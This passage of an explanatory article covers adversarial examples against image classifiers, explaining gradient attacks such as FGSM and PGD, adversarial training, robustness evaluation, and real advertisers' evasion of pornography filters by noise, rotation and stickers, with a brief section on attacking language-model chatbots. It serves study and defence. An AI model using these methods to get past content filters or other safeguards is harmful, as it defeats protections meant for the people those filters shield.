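# Pixel-Level and Semantic Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision

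## Adversarial examples and how they are made

An adversarial example is an image designed to make a computer-vision model err. In the best-known cases, someone alters a photograph that the model labels correctly, and the model then gives it a wrong label, such as "ostrich", even though people can't see the change. Researchers have studied such images intensively since 2013. Some worry about attackers who would gain from fooling a model, and others want to know why models label images so differently when they look the same to people.

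Most of this research concerns pixel-level perturbations, which are found by adjusting pixel values directly. They are usually tiny and look like noise. A smaller literature covers semantic attacks, which change an image's content in ways a person can describe, such as a new colour, a different background or an added object. Both kinds of attack use much the same mathematics.

### Classifiers and attackers

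An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives the image as a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A neural network combines these values with its parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers, through a series of layers that produces one score for each class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability.

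*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an earlier image. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition, which requires a small alteration of an image that the model handles correctly. A photograph with a visibly changed background can therefore meet only the broader definition.

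An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives the image any wrong label, such as calling a cat a dog. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong label in advance, called the target class. The difference matters most when there are many labels. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has a thousand classes, many of them dog breeds, so an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another.

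Attackers also differ in what they know. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can therefore compute a gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. With black-box access, the attacker has no parameters or gradients and can at most submit images and see the model's answers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises anyone testing a defence to assume white-box access, following the old cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

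### Measuring the size of a change

Write the original image as $x$ and the change as $\delta$, a list of numbers to add to the pixel values. A norm condenses $\delta$ into a single size. Two norms recur throughout the field:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}\,,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| .$$

The L2 norm is straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. One change can be larger than another in L2 norm but smaller in L-infinity norm. For example, shifting every value of a 224 × 224 image by 4/255 gives an L2 norm of about 6.1 and an L-infinity norm of 0.016, while turning one black pixel white gives an L2 norm of about 1.7 and an L-infinity norm of 1, the largest possible.

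A norm-bounded attack is a search for the most damaging change within a fixed size $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\quad 0\le x_i+\delta_i\le 1 .$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $y$ is the correct label, and $p$ is 2 or infinity. The last condition ensures that the result is a valid image. A targeted attack instead minimises the loss for the target class. One can also search for the smallest change that causes the error.

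Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed the problem in this second form in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that gave adversarial examples their name. For a photograph and a target label, they looked for the change with the smallest L2 norm that made the network output that label. Finding an exact solution is infeasible for a neural network, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the target label, and adjusted the weight until the label flipped. The method worked for every sample on every network they tried. In one figure, AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labels every photograph in a randomly chosen set "ostrich" after alterations that are hard to see.

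They also compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, measuring the typical change per pixel on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 made a network misclassify every image. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but half were still classified correctly. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on separate data, so a quirk of one training run could not explain the errors.

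### One step along the gradient

L-BFGS is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The attacker computes the gradient once, then changes each pixel value by $\varepsilon$, the maximum allowed under the L-infinity bound, raising it where the gradient is positive and lowering it where the gradient is negative.

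The method came out of a claim about why adversarial examples exist. Suppose that a model's score is just a weighted sum of the pixel values, $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Moving each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its own weight's sign changes the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which equals $\varepsilon m n$ for $n$ values whose weights have average magnitude $m$. For a 224 × 224 colour image with $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 4/255$,

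$$\tfrac{4}{255}\times 0.01\times 150{,}528\approx 23.6 .$$

No single value has moved by more than 1.6% of its range. In a two-class model that turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, a shift of 23.6 multiplies the odds between the classes by roughly 18 billion. If the same small changes have random signs, their contributions mostly cancel, which is why random noise does so little. With every weight at magnitude 0.01, the typical shift is then about 0.06, nearly 400 times smaller. When the signs match the weights, the shift grows with the number of pixels, while the L-infinity norm stays the same.

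For a linear model, the one-step attack is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on attacked ones. Deep networks are linear only within separate regions of their input space, and the linear explanation fits them less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption and found that an image and its attacked version lie in different linear regions, and that the network is significantly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above still shows that many tiny changes can add up, but it does not fully explain what happens inside a deep network.

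### Many small steps

If the gradient changes along the way, an attacker does better to recompute it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned the one-step attack into a loop:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Move every pixel value by a small amount, in their case 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, in the direction of the gradient's sign.
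3. Pull back any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, or outside the valid range.
4. Repeat. With $\varepsilon = 8$, their rule gives ten rounds.

They also ran a targeted version that steers each image towards the class the classifier considers least likely, so that it might label a dog as an aeroplane. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the one-step attack halved a strong classifier's accuracy even at $\varepsilon = 2$, but larger values reduced it little further until the noise began to destroy the image. The looped attacks made finer changes and fooled the classifier more often at the small values of $\varepsilon$ that matter in practice.

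In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started the same loop from a random point within the allowed range, and made this method, projected gradient descent, the standard one. "Projected" refers to the pulling back in step 3. To check whether such a search gets stuck at a poor solution, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from these results that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better.

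### Adversarial training

The same paper put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big(\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big).$$

The inner maximisation is the norm-bounded attack. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it lowers the average loss on attacked images. In practice, adversarial training involves attacking each image in a training batch using the model's current parameters, then updating the parameters on the attacked images with their correct labels. The process repeats with the next batch, using the updated model.

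Goodfellow and colleagues had already cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on a mixture of clean digits and digits altered by a one-step attack. But a model trained this way can adapt to one particular attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step images with a larger $\varepsilon$, the networks had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Training on images made with projected gradient descent, the stronger attack, worked better. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, with $\varepsilon = 8$ on the scale to 255. Their network correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% of images attacked with 20 gradient steps. A network of the same design trained in the ordinary way did better on unaltered images, labelling 95.2% correctly. Training against the stronger attack also required a larger network,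 because small ones ended up giving every image the same label.

### Robust accuracy and its upper bound

That 45.8% is the network's measured robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classified correctly under a specified attack. True robust accuracy counts an image only if no allowed change can make the model err. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run an attack and count the images on which it fails. The attack will miss successful changes to some of those images, so the measured value is an upper bound on the true one. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, this bound fell as the attack took more steps, from 56.1% with one step to 50.0% with seven and 45.8% with 20 on the same network.

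A model's robust accuracy can be much lower than its published figure. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. It counts a model as fooled on an image if any of the four succeeds. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that shorten their steps when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models with defences. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one, and for 13 it was more than ten percentage points lower. One CIFAR-10 model dropped from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

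Some models appear more robust than they are partly because of numerical rounding. When a model's scores are very far apart, the usual loss becomes so flat that a computer rounds its gradient to zero, and a gradient attack has nothing to follow. One defended model kept 79.67% accuracy against gradient descent on the usual loss, but only 41.16% against a loss that ignores the overall scale of the scores. The first figure was higher because the attack had stalled.

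A mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, since it guarantees that no change of a given size fools the model on particular images. For one MNIST model, a proof shows that robust accuracy is at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack shows that it is at most 93.96%. Bounds this close are unusual. Carlini and colleagues note that proofs often require too much computation even for networks of modest size, so most published figures come from attacks alone.

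AutoAttack has since become the common test of robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to score defended models. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard included more than 120 of these models and also listed the best known value for each. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still describes the problem as unsolved. In that study, an undefended CIFAR-10 network classified 94.78% of clean images correctly, but none under attack at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. One of the most robust networks in the study reached 71.07% under attack.

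### Image generators and latent representations

Everything so far has adjusted pixels. An attacker who wants to change the content of a picture needs other controls, and an image generator provides them. A generator is a neural network that works in the opposite direction from a classifier: it takes a list of numbers $z$ and produces an image $G(z)$. In a generative adversarial network, a common type, $z$ is often a few hundred random numbers. The generator learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real photographs. (The word "adversarial" here refers to that competition and has nothing to do with attacks.)

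An image's latent representation is the set of numbers from which the generator produces it. These include $z$ and the arrays of values that each of the generator's layers passes to the next. While altering a pixel value affects only that pixel, altering a latent value can change the shape of an ear, the texture of a coat or the whole setting, because the layers that follow turn it into many coordinated pixel changes.

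Gradients pass through a generator just as they pass through a classifier. An attacker who has both networks can join them and search for a latent change that raises the classifier's loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(\theta,\,G(z+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The procedure repeats small steps, as before, but the limit on the size of $\delta$ now applies to the latent values, while the pixels may change by any amount.

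### Two changes to one photograph

Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated their method with a photograph of a panda. They raised or lowered each pixel value by 0.007, according to the sign of the gradient, and GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the result a gibbon. The altered photograph looks the same as the original. Magnified, the change resembles coloured static, and no one could reproduce it from a verbal description.

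Suppose instead that someone tints the panda's white fur light brown. This instruction is easy for anyone to follow, and the animal is still recognizably a panda. If the tint changes some pixel values by 50 out of 255, its L-infinity norm is about 0.2, some 28 times the size of the static, so a search restricted to 0.007 could not find it. Whether the tint also fools the classifier has to be tested. People already use visible changes to get past automatic copyright checks. Gilmer and colleagues point to illegal streamers of pay-per-view matches, who crop the picture or re-film a television screen, and whose viewers watch even though they can see the changes.

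## Why research focused on small pixel changes

Norm-bounded attacks, which limit how much an image's pixel values can change, became the standard research problem largely because they are convenient. A researcher who attacks a classifier by tinting a panda's fur brown has to decide how brown the fur may become and ask people whether the animal still looks like a panda. Changing each pixel value by at most 4/255 avoids both steps. Proponents of norm-bounded attacks also make claims about human vision, which hold up fairly well, and weaker claims about real attackers.

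### The case for a size limit

To count a model's errors, a researcher needs the correct label of every image. People have already labelled the test images, but an attack produces thousands of new ones. If the change is too small to alter what an image shows, researchers can reuse the original label. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation, and point out that no comparable automatic method exists for images further from the original. By their account, Goodfellow and colleagues meant norm-bounded attacks as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. This account is first-hand, since Goodfellow is an author of both papers.

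An altered image reliably keeps its original label only if the limit on pixel changes is small. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an L-infinity limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any photograph into the same grey rectangle by setting every value to 0.5. Neither a person nor a classifier could label that image correctly.

A fixed limit also makes results comparable, because two laboratories that use the same test images, norm and $\varepsilon$ are working on the same problem. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty defence papers with nearly identical rules, in which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it within a norm bound. Carlini and colleagues add that nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without some limit on the attacker. An unrestricted attacker could always win by replacing the image or tampering with the model's parameters.

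Research grew quickly under these rules. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, reported more than 2,300 papers on attacks against machine learning in six years. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, expected the number of papers on adversarial robustness to pass 8,000 by 2024. Both figures include work on data other than images, such as text and sound.

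The problem also suits the available mathematics. Gradient attacks work well on pixels because their values vary almost continuously, and a norm limit makes proofs possible. In the two-class linear model described earlier, no change within 4/255 can shift the score by more than about 23.6. If a photograph scores 30 above the threshold between the classes, no such change can alter its label, and researchers can prove this without running an attack.

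For deep networks, Mangal and colleagues recommend a related method, which is to train the network so that there is a known limit on how fast its scores can change as the image changes (a Lipschitz bound). If the gap between the two highest scores can shrink by at most $K$ per unit of L2 distance, an image with a gap of $g$ keeps its label under every change smaller than $g/K$. Networks trained without proofs in mind are much harder to check. Even for a small adversarially trained network, leading methods could take five minutes per image and still settled at most about 80% of cases.

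Proofs appeal to researchers because tests based on attacks have often overestimated how robust a defence is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined the defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and reported attacks that got around seven of the nine. Across three such re-examinations, Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that were less robust than their inventors had reported.

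Some of this research has goals other than security. Carlini and colleagues also want to know how badly a system can fail under unlucky conditions. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, whereas an attack searches for the failure directly. Carlini and colleagues also see robustness as a measure of progress towards human abilities. Some classifiers do better than people on ordinary images, yet small changes can reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing.

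Mangal and colleagues make a similar point with a thought experiment. A classifier labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture, and tennis balls often appeared with dogs in its training images. The classifier might still do well on most photographs, but it relies on the wrong feature. They argue that a network whose label changes with meaningless noise has the same fault. This is a good reason to study small pixel changes even if no attacker ever uses them.

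Carlini and colleagues accept that a model can resist norm-bounded attacks and still fail against realistic ones. But they say it is "almost certainly the case" that a model that fails against norm-bounded attacks will also fail against realistic ones. If so, any secure model must be able to resist norm-bounded attacks.

### What real attackers are free to do

Gilmer and colleagues asked what limits attackers face when they try to fool real products, and distinguished five levels of freedom an attacker might have.

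| Attacker's freedom | Limit on the image | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | People cannot tell it from a given original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | It still shows what the given original showed | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | It looks genuine to a person | Someone in disguise entering an area from which they are banned |
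| Content-constrained input | It carries some required content | A spam picture that advertises a product |
| Unconstrained input | None | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The pay-per-view streamer mentioned earlier has to start from one particular broadcast and keep the fight watchable, but his viewers cooperate with him. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a person has no cooperative audience, but only has to keep the victim recognisable. A spammer doesn't start from an existing picture, and can design the whole image to get past a filter.

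Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system where an attacker would need to make a change indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Subtlety can help an attacker, since it may delay detection or make the attack easier to deny. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can still try a visible one.

They applied the same test to the examples that defence papers use. The most popular is a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misses it. An attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, because signs blow over. Drivers who want to avoid traffic cameras can buy a clear spray meant to overexpose photographs of their number plates. The spray is supposed to defeat a human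 reviewer as well as a program, while adversarial noise would not defeat the human.

An attacker can also submit unaltered images and wait for a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Adversarial training can make it succeed more often. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images made more than twice as many mistakes on unaltered images as its ordinarily trained counterpart.

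Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, and the paper records his view separately. He argued that the rate of ordinary errors is a poor guide to security because attackers want errors that are easy to find, repeatable, and effective against several models. How much ordinary accuracy to give up should depend on how often attackers appear. According to a calculation reproduced in the paper, one defended model is a better choice than the undefended model only if attacks of the specified kind make up more than 7.1% of inputs.

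Gilmer and colleagues also tested visible attacks. They took the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity limit of 0.3, and changed only the background, leaving a margin around each handwritten digit. The digits stayed readable, but the network's robust accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the picture at a random angle, used neither the model's parameters nor its training data and typically needed six attempts. In this case at least, solving the toy problem of L-infinity robustness had not helped with a slightly different problem.

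### Replies to the objection

Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, call the norm-bounded problem "highly limited" and agree that it doesn't match real threats. They still consider it a "useful exercise" because precisely defining what the attacker may do helps researchers build defences on clear principles and show when those defences fail.

Mangal and colleagues go further and defend the problem itself, though they state the criticism more sharply than Gilmer and colleagues did. The criticism is that the imagined attacker is too weak, since real attackers may make large changes, and also too strong, since few of them can set every pixel as they please. They answer that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for safe use, and that methods developed for norms have proved useful elsewhere. For example, the rotated versions of a photograph do not form a neat region around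 the original in pixel space, but a program can describe each rotation with a few numbers, and a researcher can place a norm bound on those. The search through latent values described earlier works similarly.

This is a good argument for keeping the methods, but a weaker one for limiting pixel changes, since a researcher who cares about rotation can bound the angle directly.

They also argue that nobody can write down a formal rule for when two images mean the same thing. A second network could compare the images' meanings, but an attacker might fool both that network and the classifier, and any proof that relied on the comparison would then be worthless. This explains why researchers chose pixel norms, but it doesn't show that a model with good results under those norms is safer in use. Researchers may just have worked on the part of the problem they could measure.

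Their strongest argument is that a proof can end a contest between attackers and defenders that could otherwise go on for years. Once someone has proved that no change within $\varepsilon$, measured by a given norm, alters an image's label, no future attack within that bound can succeed on that image. However, the guarantee covers only that image, that norm and that $\varepsilon$, and the pay-per-view streamer isn't restricted to any of them. Mangal and colleagues themselves observe that companies keep deploying vulnerable models and that few have adopted defences with proofs.

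Gilmer and colleagues had suggested resolving the dispute by presenting most of this work as research on machine learning and dropping the claims about security. Their objections do not affect the comparison with human vision.

### When failure carries over to other attacks

The claim that failure against small changes implies failure against realistic ones depends on what the realistic attacker can do. Let $S$ be the set of all pixel changes within the norm limit, and let $T$ be the set of changes that some particular attacker can make. The model fails on $S$ for a given image if at least one change in $S$ produces a wrong label:

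$$\exists\,\delta\in S:\; F(x+\delta)\neq y .$$

Here $F(x+\delta)$ is the model's label for the altered image. If $T$ contains everything in $S$, it also contains the damaging change, so the model must fail on $T$ too. If $T$ leaves out part of $S$, the damaging change may be in the missing part, so failure on $S$ doesn't guarantee failure on $T$.

The linear model gives a simple counterexample. Suppose that half of its 150,528 weights are $+0.01$ and half are $-0.01$. An attacker who can set every pixel value separately shifts the score by 23.6 with changes of only 4/255, enough to flip the label of any image whose score is closer than that to the threshold. A different attacker can only brighten the picture, which adds the same amount $t$ to every value. The score then changes by

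$$75{,}264\times 0.01\,t\;-\;75{,}264\times 0.01\,t\;=\;0 .$$

Brightening an image visibly changes it but does not affect the model's label, as long as no pixel value reaches its maximum of 1. The same model is extremely vulnerable to small pixel changes.

No real network is this simple, but someone who repaints a car or waits for fog is in a similar position to the attacker who brightens the picture. Paint and fog alter thousands of pixels in patterns that depend on the object and the light. An attacker can't use either to raise one pixel by 4/255 and lower its neighbour by the same amount. So a network that fails against pixel noise won't necessarily fail against paint or fog. Carlini and colleagues wrote "almost certainly" rather than offering a proof, so they may still be right about most networks in use. Their prediction has to be tested for each kind of attack.

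People who upload image files, by contrast, can set every pixel, so for them $T$ can contain $S$ and the implication holds. They may have little use for it, though. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that an attacker who controls the pixels can replace the whole picture with a different one. They drew on a study at Microsoft in which they had full access to deployed systems with millions of users.

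An attacker who needs to keep the content, such as a streamer or someone posting forbidden pictures, cannot use replacement. The implication matters most for these attackers, but it shows only that a damaging change exists. They still have to find it, usually without access to the model's parameters.

### What attackers have done

The best evidence on this group comes from *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019). Advertisers of illegal services post pornographic pictures containing contact details, such as a web address or telephone number, and alter the pictures to get past automatic filters. Yuan and colleagues collected 4,042,698 images from two Chinese social media sites in 2018. They built a detector that looks for text or a QR code, finds the people in the picture, and checks each person separately to reduce the effect of noise elsewhere in the image. It found 4,353 altered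 advertisements that had escaped at least one of four widely used filters, including Google's and Yahoo's.

The alterations were easy to see. Advertisers had added random noise to 48.9% of the pictures and stickers or other coverings to 34.8%. They had rotated 24.9% and blurred 19.0%. Colour changes, added textures and see-through overlays were much rarer, at 3.7%, 3.0% and 1.0%. Many pictures combined several methods, and 816 combined at least three. Although these methods were simple, the most successful filter caught only 39.7% of the altered pictures, and 35.6% got past all four filters.

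Yuan and colleagues then applied five of these methods to 250 unaltered pornographic pictures and tested the results on the Google and Yahoo filters. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees made little difference, but rotating it diagonally made it much harder to detect. Green pictures were harder to detect than red ones, probably because the filters relied on skin colour. An advertiser could find either weakness by trial and error.

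They also searched their collection for near-invisible changes that fooled all four filters, and found none. That result is weaker than it looks because the search covered pictures that their own detector had flagged, and a subtle change that fooled all four filters might have fooled the detector too. The images also date from 2018, when tools for making such changes were less familiar outside research.

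*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written by researchers from universities and companies such as Meta and Norton, examines the gap between research and practice. It reports abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a single attacker who had computed gradients for a real attack.

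More recent work repeats this finding but adds little to it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues as finding no concrete evidence that an attacker has used gradients to evade intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for break-ins. The finding may not hold for images, because outsiders can't see the gradients of these systems' models, and the features of network traffic depend on one another in ways that pixels don't.

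Evtimov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from inside a company. They found that unsophisticated attacks were more probable than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. Many weaknesses came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and more accurate models would not have removed them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system.

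This evidence shows that simple, visible methods are common and often succeed. It is much weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because a good near-invisible attack produces a normal-looking picture that investigators have little reason to examine. Attackers might also adopt harder methods if filters could detect rotated pictures and stickers.

### Slow progress on the simple problem

Norm-bounded attacks may be only a toy problem, but much of the field has turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, without solving it. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that robustness to small changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that many tests of defences still lack rigour. They consider the situation worse for large language models.

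Everyone can agree that an attack on an image classifier succeeds if, say, the change stays within 8/255 and the label is wrong. An attack on a chatbot may count as successful if the chatbot produces "harmful" text, which has no formal definition. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the text, but that model can make mistakes or be open to attack itself. There is also no natural limit on what an attacker may type. Gradients help less because text consists of separate symbols that can't shift by a small amount, and people still find better attacks by hand than programs do. Companies may also change their models without notice, so nobody can repeat an earlier test.

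Rando and colleagues conclude that researchers who want scientific understanding should pick narrow, well-defined problems, as they once did with pixel norms. They argue that if the field can't make progress on those, it has little hope with vaguer ones. They also report the opposite view, that the older problem was always a stand-in for real security, which researchers are at last working on.

Their inference is sound for measurement, since people who struggle to evaluate defences under exact rules are unlikely to do better under vague ones. It is less convincing for security as a whole. The norm-bounded attacker can change every pixel, and usually knows the model's parameters and has unlimited attempts. A company can take some of these advantages away. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first try, even with thorough knowledge of the system, and suggested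 that a service should stop answering someone who submits several suspicious inputs. This would make attacks harder without improving the model's robust accuracy.

Semantic attacks on classifiers are easier to evaluate than attacks on chatbots because the image still has one correct label, but there is no agreed limit on which changes an attack may make. As a practical substitute, Gilmer and colleagues proposed choosing several families of changes that people accept as preserving the content, keeping at least one family out of training, and then testing the model on it. Different laboratories could compare their results, but only for the families on the list, and people would still have to decide which changes belong on it.

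## When a change counts as imperceptible

Norm-bounded attacks depend on the assumption that people won't notice a small enough change to the pixels and will still give the image its original label. Papers often call such changes "imperceptible", but the word can refer to four different properties.

A change is small in norm if its measured size stays below a limit. A computer can check this. The change is imperceptible if a person can't tell the altered image from the original under stated viewing conditions, such as a given screen, distance and time. It is label-preserving if people would still put the image in the same category. The altered image is unsuspicious if someone who sees it without the original would have no reason to suspect tampering.

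| Altered image | Property it has | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A plain black picture with one pixel turned white | Small in L2 norm (1.7) | Imperceptible |
| A mushroom, viewed as a thumbnail, without the thin ring on its stem that identifies the species | Imperceptible at that size | Label-preserving |
| A panda with a square of coloured static in one corner | Label-preserving | Unsuspicious |
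| A different, genuine photograph in place of the original | Unsuspicious | Small in norm |

The mushroom example involves two viewing conditions. Nobody can see the missing ring in the thumbnail, but an expert who opens the full-size picture would name a different species. If people judge both the visibility of the change and the label under the same conditions, an imperceptible change must preserve the label, because people can't give different labels to images they can't tell apart, except by guessing.

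Attackers seldom need all four properties. The pay-per-view streamer, for example, only needs a label-preserving change.

### Large changes that look small

Take a 224 × 224 picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, and shift the stripes sideways by one pixel. Every black value becomes white and every white value becomes black, so all 150,528 values change by 1. The L-infinity norm is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 norm is

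$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388 .$$

Changing every value by 4/255 gives an L2 norm of only about 6.1. Yet the two striped pictures look the same side by side. Someone who saw them alternate rapidly in the same place might notice a flicker, so a claim that a change is imperceptible has to include the viewing conditions.

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reproduces two 32 × 32 photographs, one of a dog and one of a horse, that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. A network then labelled the dog a cat and the horse a truck. People would hardly notice the difference from the originals, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values had changed in each photograph, and the L2 norm of the change was at least 15.83. Defences built for norm-bounded attacks failed against changes of this kind.

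Sharif and colleagues used such cases in a more general argument. Let $D(x,\hat x)$ be the distance between an image and its altered version. Staying within a limit $\varepsilon$ is necessary for similarity if

$$\hat x \text{ looks similar to } x \;\Rightarrow\; D(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon ,$$

and sufficient if the arrow also holds in the opposite direction. The stripes and the rotated dog show that a small norm isn't necessary. An attacker who only searches within the limit will therefore miss some changes that people would overlook, and a defender who only trains within it remains exposed to them. If a small norm isn't sufficient either, the defender may be training a network to give labels that people would reject.

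### Small changes that people notice

To test whether a small norm is enough, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small images, choosing from ten categories. Some saw the original images, some saw versions altered to fool a network, and some saw versions altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. The table gives the average share of correct labels. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ.

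| Limit on the change | Originals | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: on average 4% to 5% of pixels, handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6, CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity: 0.1, CIFAR-10 photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits, a team member edited each picture by hand while watching the network's answers, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. People were also confident in their wrong answers, because a few well-placed strokes can turn one digit into another.

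The results for photographs undermine normal practice less than they appear to, because the limits tested were more than three times the usual ones. The usual CIFAR-10 limit is 8/255, or about 0.03, compared with 0.1 here. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.7, compared with 6 in the table. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might be sufficient, and say they are not disputing that published adversarial examples were imperceptible. Their experiment also measured how people labelled the images, which doesn't show whether they noticed the changes, since people can often read a digit correctly while seeing stray marks around it.

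Some norms are safer than others for assuming that a changed image keeps its original label. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared pairs of handwritten digits and found a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart in L2 norm. Adding or subtracting 0.3 at every pixel, the limit used for the MNIST network described earlier, gives an L2 norm of 8.4, although the digit normally stays readable. An L2 limit that allowed this noise would also allow the 7 to become a 9. The L-infinity norm correctly ranks the noise as the smaller change, at 0.3 compared with 0.996 for the pair of digits.

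The L-infinity norm has its own weakness because it ignores how many pixels change. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls it a "reasonable but arbitrary choice" for this reason. A faint pattern across a clear sky may be easier to see than a single white pixel, even though its L-infinity norm is far smaller.

### A distance learned from human judgements

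Several similarity measures are designed to match human vision more closely than a norm does. An older one, structural similarity (SSIM), gives identical images a score of 1. Sharif and colleagues found that it can score images with an obvious difference above images that look nearly the same. It gave 0.95 to a portrait and a version with another actor's face swapped in, but 0.87 to a portrait and a noisy copy of it. The horse and its slightly rotated version scored only 0.36.

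Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, used the internal values of a neural network instead. Their measure is called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), and it compares images $x$ and $x_0$ in four steps:

1. Run both images through a network trained for another task, such as AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and record the values at several layers. At layer $l$ they form a grid of $H_l\times W_l$ positions, with a list of numbers at each position. Each number shows how strongly the network responds there to some pattern, such as an edge.
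2. Divide each list by its L2 norm, so that only the relative strengths of the responses matter. Call the resulting lists $\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}$ for $x$ and $\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw}$ for $x_0$.
3. At each position, subtract one list from the other and multiply every difference by a weight from the list $w_l$, so that some patterns count more than others.
4. Square the results and add them up at each position. Take the average over all positions in a layer, then add the layers together.

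As a formula,

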